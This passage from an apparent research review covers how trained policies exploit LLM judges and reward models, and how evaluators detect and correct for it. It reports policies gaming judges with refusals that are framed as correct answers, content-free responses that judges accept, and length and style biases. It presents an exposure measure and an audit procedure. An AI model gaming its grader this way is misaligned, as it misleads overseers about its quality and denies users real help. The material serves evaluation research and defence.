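Training policies against them gave very different results. With judges that didn't reason, the training judge's score rose towards the maximum while the reference judge's score eventually fell. Using larger judges only delayed the fall. With the two reasoning judges, both scores rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A developer who relied on the reference judge would have concluded that using reasoning judges had solved the problem.

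Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. The policy consistently refused the user's request and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as the correct response. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop the reference judge from accepting it.

The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 85.2%. The benchmark used a different judge, different prompts and pairwise instead of pointwise judging, so the policy had learned more than the details of one scoring prompt. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another policy, which was trained with a pairwise reasoning judge and relied on similar methods, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2%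 on the harder prompts.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so these results don't show that judges from other companies would be equally vulnerable. Policies based on two other models also did less well on the benchmark, even though their scores from the reference judge had risen.

The reasoning judges' training seems to have mattered more than reasoning itself. When Liu and colleagues trained them on the reference judge's scores but not its reasoning, the policies' scores from the reference judge fell in the usual way. Giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement to 0.90 but didn't prevent the fall either. Judges that had learned from longer reasoning produced policies with higher reference scores. Perhaps a judge that closely imitates another's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the copy also exploits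 the original.

### Empty responses

Some judges accept responses with no content, even when they are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed and the policy began to write a few generic words instead of solutions. They gave a range of judges ten content-free responses, along with the question and the reference answer. On questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 less than 1%. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 9%, so larger models were not always more reliable.

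This weakness was fairly easy to train away. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to the training data for two judges. Both judges then rejected nearly all the empty responses, including kinds not in the training data. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

A judge's weakness affects training only if the policy finds it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their frequency. A policy can learn to repeat a response that the judge reliably accepts, but it can't learn to produce random errors. In one of the studies, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final accuracy on a maths benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, which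 used an LLM judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a simple measurement before training could predict the first flaw that a policy exploits. They call the measure exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is how often the untrained policy produces a certain kind of empty response, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ is how often the judge accepts it. Their product is the expected number of rewards per step for that kind of response.

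In one run, the policy produced response A 2.13% of the time and response B 0.59% of the time. The judge accepted A on 61% of problems and B on 90%. The expected number of rewards per step was therefore about 3.3 for A and 1.4 for B. The policy exploited A first, although B would have looked riskier in a test of the judge alone.

Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote only 19 empty responses on its own in about 175,000 samples, so the researchers added 14 kinds of empty response to the data for a short round of fine-tuning. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs. This let them vary how often the policy produced each kind independently of how often the judge accepted it. The judges could see a reference answer, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

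Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified that flaw in 6 of these runs, and the policy's own tendency alone identified it in 2. The number of steps before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as expected if the policy needed a certain number of rewards to learn the behaviour.

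The predictions mostly held in further runs. In six of them, only two kinds of response were added, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure correctly predicted the first flaw every time. In another four, a rule rejected one kind of response, and in three of these exposure correctly predicted what the policy would exploit instead. In the two runs where the rule blocked the response the policy had originally exploited, the policy took only 10 to 20 steps longer than before to find a flaw.

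A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether policies could exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge that was 97.9% accurate with the model it had been fine-tuned from, which was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original model in only one.

### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no kind of empty response became common, even at exposures much higher than those that were enough on hard problems.

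GRPO's comparison within each group explains much of this difference. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted response receives an advantage, the signal that makes it more likely in future, of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts an empty response and rejects seven genuine but wrong attempts, the empty response receives an advantage of about 2.5. If five of those seven attempts are instead correct and accepted, the advantage is about 0.5. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones, so an accepted empty response had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones.

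On easy problems, an empty response may not beat the average. If the judge accepts empty responses 60% of the time and other responses 65% of the time, training will tend to make empty responses rarer. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

Exposure predicts only the first flaw. In six runs, a second kind of empty response spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the policy mostly writes one kind of empty response, the average score depends mainly on that kind instead of on honest attempts, so another kind can spread only if the judge accepts it more often.

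The evidence comes from one small policy and 14 known kinds of response that the researchers introduced. Three control runs without these responses showed no exploitation within 300 steps, though a larger policy or a longer run might produce a different exploit. Newer judges also vary widely. Qwen3.6-35B accepted one of the 14 kinds on 85% of problems but almost none of the others, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of problems.

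## Correcting scores and auditing a claimed gain

Leaderboards that rank models by pairwise wins have tried to correct for known preferences, such as a preference for longer answers. They usually fit a regression to estimate how strongly wins depend on a property, then use it to predict how often each model would win if the two answers were equal in that property.

### Length control and style control

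The benchmark AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In its first version, a model could win more often just by writing longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024) told the baseline model to be either concise or detailed, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

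Their correction fits the judge's verdicts with

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdict depends on length, and $\psi\gamma_x$ allows for some instructions being harder than others. The regression estimates all of these from past verdicts. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions to get the length-controlled win rate.

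Suppose $\theta$ is −0.4, $\phi$ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, the total is 0.36, and the model has a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

The correction reduced the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A developer could try to exploit the correction by shortening answers where the model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

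Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to human votes. Its users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages to the regression behind the ranking. Each property enters as the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

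Length had the largest coefficient (0.249), followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with the preference for length. Controlling for all four properties moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

By October 2026, the site, now called Arena, showed the style-controlled text ranking by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* page. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the site added two terms to the regression in May 2026, after finding that some voters favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) notes that style affected votes on search answers differently, so the site made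 the uncorrected ranking the default for search.

### Two ways these corrections fail

Correcting for a property by regression may also remove real differences in quality. In the example above, suppose half of the 0.76 comes from useful content in the longer answer. Removing only the bias would give a win rate of about 50%, but the correction gives 40%. LMSYS notes that working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Xu and colleagues proved that the two effects can't be separated using verdicts alone.

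Agreement with people isn't conclusive evidence either. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07), but Arena's voters also favoured longer answers.

The other problem is that the regression corrects only for the properties it includes. When Arena later added emojis and emotional tone, the ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though some of them may have been better in other ways.

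Correcting for a measured property may not remove all of its influence on scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length instructions given to one model, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The correction uses a fixed curve to describe the average effect of length, so a model can still gain at lengths where the curve fits badly. This matters more under optimisation, which can push texts far from those used to fit the curve.

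### Changing the judge's instructions

Evaluators can also try to make the judge less biased instead of correcting its scores afterwards. Soumik compared nine set-ups, including a plain prompt, on the five judges whose preferences for markdown and expansion were described earlier. In one set-up, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. In another, it reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The combined set-up used both methods and added a five-part rubric. The table shows how often the judges matched the human verdict on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and the agreed correct choice on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficial appeal.

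| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 78.5% |

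On MT-Bench, the combined set-up helped Claude, Flash and probably Llama. The gains for Claude and Flash clearly survive a correction for the 20 comparisons. Soumik is inconsistent about whether Claude's 7.3-point gain from step-by-step reasoning alone also survives.

Judging in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, where one answer is always better, so every tie is a mistake. On MT-Bench, people declared ties in 24% of pairs, and Flash's share of ties rose from 4% to 16% under the combined set-up. Part of Flash's gain may therefore come from declaring more ties. That can't explain Claude's gain, because its share of ties fell from 24% to 12%.

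The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points without reducing its bias towards markdown, which was +0.68 with the plain prompt and +0.73 with the combined one. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the bias to +0.49. A developer who chose the set-up with the best agreement would therefore have kept a bias that a writer could exploit.

### Judges that review their own verdicts

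Yin and colleagues tested two other remedies on three newer judges and seven biases, with 500 cases for each bias. One is a warning in the prompt that names the bias. The other, self-debiasing, has the judge analyse its first verdict for signs of the bias and then decide again. They also tried an external critic, a model fine-tuned to detect four of the seven biases. The results for Gemma 4 26B, the weakest judge on most tests, show where each method helped:

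| Test | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing | External critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% |
| Invented authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Same verdict in both orders | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The exception was gpt-oss-120b on position bias, where its verdicts became slightly less consistent when the answers were swapped. For all three judges, a warning worked better than self-debiasing against invented citations, perhaps because the judge discounts the citation before evaluating the answer.

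The method works best when the user already knows which bias to look for. With Claude Opus 4.6, asking about length bias by name raised accuracy from 94.0% to 98.6%, listing all seven biases raised it to 97.8%, and asking about "any systematic bias" raised it only to 94.8%. For several other biases, the general question worked about as well as the specific one.

The tests of authority, confidence and formatting have a more serious limitation, because the feature being tested always appeared in the wrong answer. A judge that overcorrected by marking down every citation would have scored well on these tests. Testing for overcorrection would require cases where the better answer has the citations or the neater layout.

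### Reading preferences from activations

A judge may also contain useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict human verdicts from a judge's internal activations. On adversarial LLMBar pairs, the probes were right 84.6% of the time, while the verdicts of 50 open-weight judges were right only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders.

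Much of this improvement could come from learning that the longer answer is usually worse on this benchmark. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contained some information about quality that was not reflected in the verdicts.

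Probes helped most where length alone predicted the human labels well. Across eight benchmarks, the accuracy of a length-only classifier had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain. The researchers suggest using a probe when that accuracy is at least about 75%. On the two benchmarks where length predicted the labels least well, probes did slightly worse than averaging the verdicts over both answer orders. Probes also had no advantage when a judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

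A probe needs human labels for the kind of text it will grade and access to the judge's activations. Deleting the judge's internal direction for length does not replace a probe, because doing so removed the length bias but left the judge's agreement with people unchanged.

The researchers also used probes to label training data. On LLMBar, a small model reached 46.3% accuracy when trained on a judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels, and 82.5% when trained on human labels. The labels covered a fixed pool of answers, which is an easier test for the probe than letting a policy search for texts that it overrates.

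### Training a reward model on its failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, carried out such a search on purpose. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find texts that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. For texts above that threshold, the policy's reward is

$$s_1 - \lambda s_2$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two models' scores and $\lambda$ is greater than 1. The researchers pair each text found this way with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary answer as better, and retrain the reward model with about 1,000 such pairs added. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

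The attacks were effective against large reward models. Four annotators, who didn't know which method had produced each text, agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of cases. Each model had its own weakness. One rewarded answers that repeated the prompt, another accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and a third gave high scores to text without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all to the other models.

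The three-part model of scores explains why the method finds this kind of error:

$$s_1 - \lambda s_2 = u_1 - \lambda u_2 - (\lambda - 1)(q + c)$$

The search favours texts with a large judge-specific error $u_1$ and, because $\lambda$ is greater than 1, disfavours texts with a large shared error $c$. It is therefore unlikely to find a preference that both reward models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the search misses texts that every model overrates.

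Policies trained against reward models hardened with Adv-RM kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later decline. Adv-RM took about three times as much computing time as ordinary training. These results come from the method's developers. Zhao and colleagues later succeeded in training judges to reject empty responses, but they didn't test Adv-RM's automatic search.

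### A worked audit

None of these corrections can establish that a particular gain is real. That takes a series of comparisons, each designed to rule out another explanation. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts for rewriting answers to health questions and reports that the best one, which makes answers open with a confident conclusion, raised the training judge's score by 0.9 points out of 10.

The audit starts with 200 new answers, because the winning prompt may have been lucky on the old ones. Here the gain is 0.8 points. The remaining checks, with invented results, are:

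| Check | Result | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same-content pairs: the rewrite must keep every claim and add none | Gain falls to 0.5 | The judge rewards added content |
| Placebo rewrite: the same model paraphrases without following the rules | Placebo gains 0.2 | Any rewrite by this model scores higher |
| Edits in both directions: a further rewrite puts a cautious conclusion last | 0.3 below the placebo | Any substantial edit scores higher |
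| Held-out judges from three other model families | 0.3, 0.2 and 0.0 above the placebo | The gain is specific to the training judge |
| Blinded human readers | No difference from the placebo, give or take 0.2 | The judges share an error |
| Factual check of the full rewrites | Wrong claims rise from 3.0% to 4.5% | The answers read better but are less accurate |

The same-content rewrite scores 0.5 points above the original and the placebo scores 0.2 above it, so the rules account for 0.3 points of the claimed 0.8-point gain. The opposite rewrite changes the text just as much but lowers the score, which links the 0.3 points to the rules. Because the rules change both where the conclusion appears and how confidently it is stated, the team would need separate rewrites to tell which matters.

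On average, the held-out judges score the rewrite 0.17 points higher than the placebo, a little over half of the training judge's 0.3, so the gain is not purely judge-specific. The individual results are more informative than the average, since one judge's scores showed no improvement.

Human readers can expose an error that all the judges share, provided they don't know which version is which. In this audit, each reader scores only one version of an answer. If the difference between two versions of an answer has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 200 answers give a margin of error of

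$$1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.21$$

The readers' result makes a true gain of 0.3 unlikely but doesn't rule out one of 0.17. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many answers.

If readers compare pairs instead, randomising the order helps to catch careless readers. One volunteer in Soumik's study chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. Because the order was random, these choices carried no information about formatting, and Soumik excluded them. Human results often arrive later than judges' scores. Arena, for example, labels scores based on a reward model's votes as "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

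The factual check has to cover the rewrites that the team would publish, including any added content. Suppose the originals make 2,000 claims, of which 60 are wrong, and the full rewrites make 2,400, of which 108 are wrong. Some of the new errors may come from the added claims and others from more confident wording, such as changing "may reduce" to "reduces". A judge or a lay reader could easily miss both kinds. For questions with short definite answers, a judge that writes its own answer first can do some of the checking, but for health advice a person usually has to compare each claim with a source.

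When the gain comes from training rather than rewriting, the placebo has to be another training run. Zhou, for example, used one that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval.
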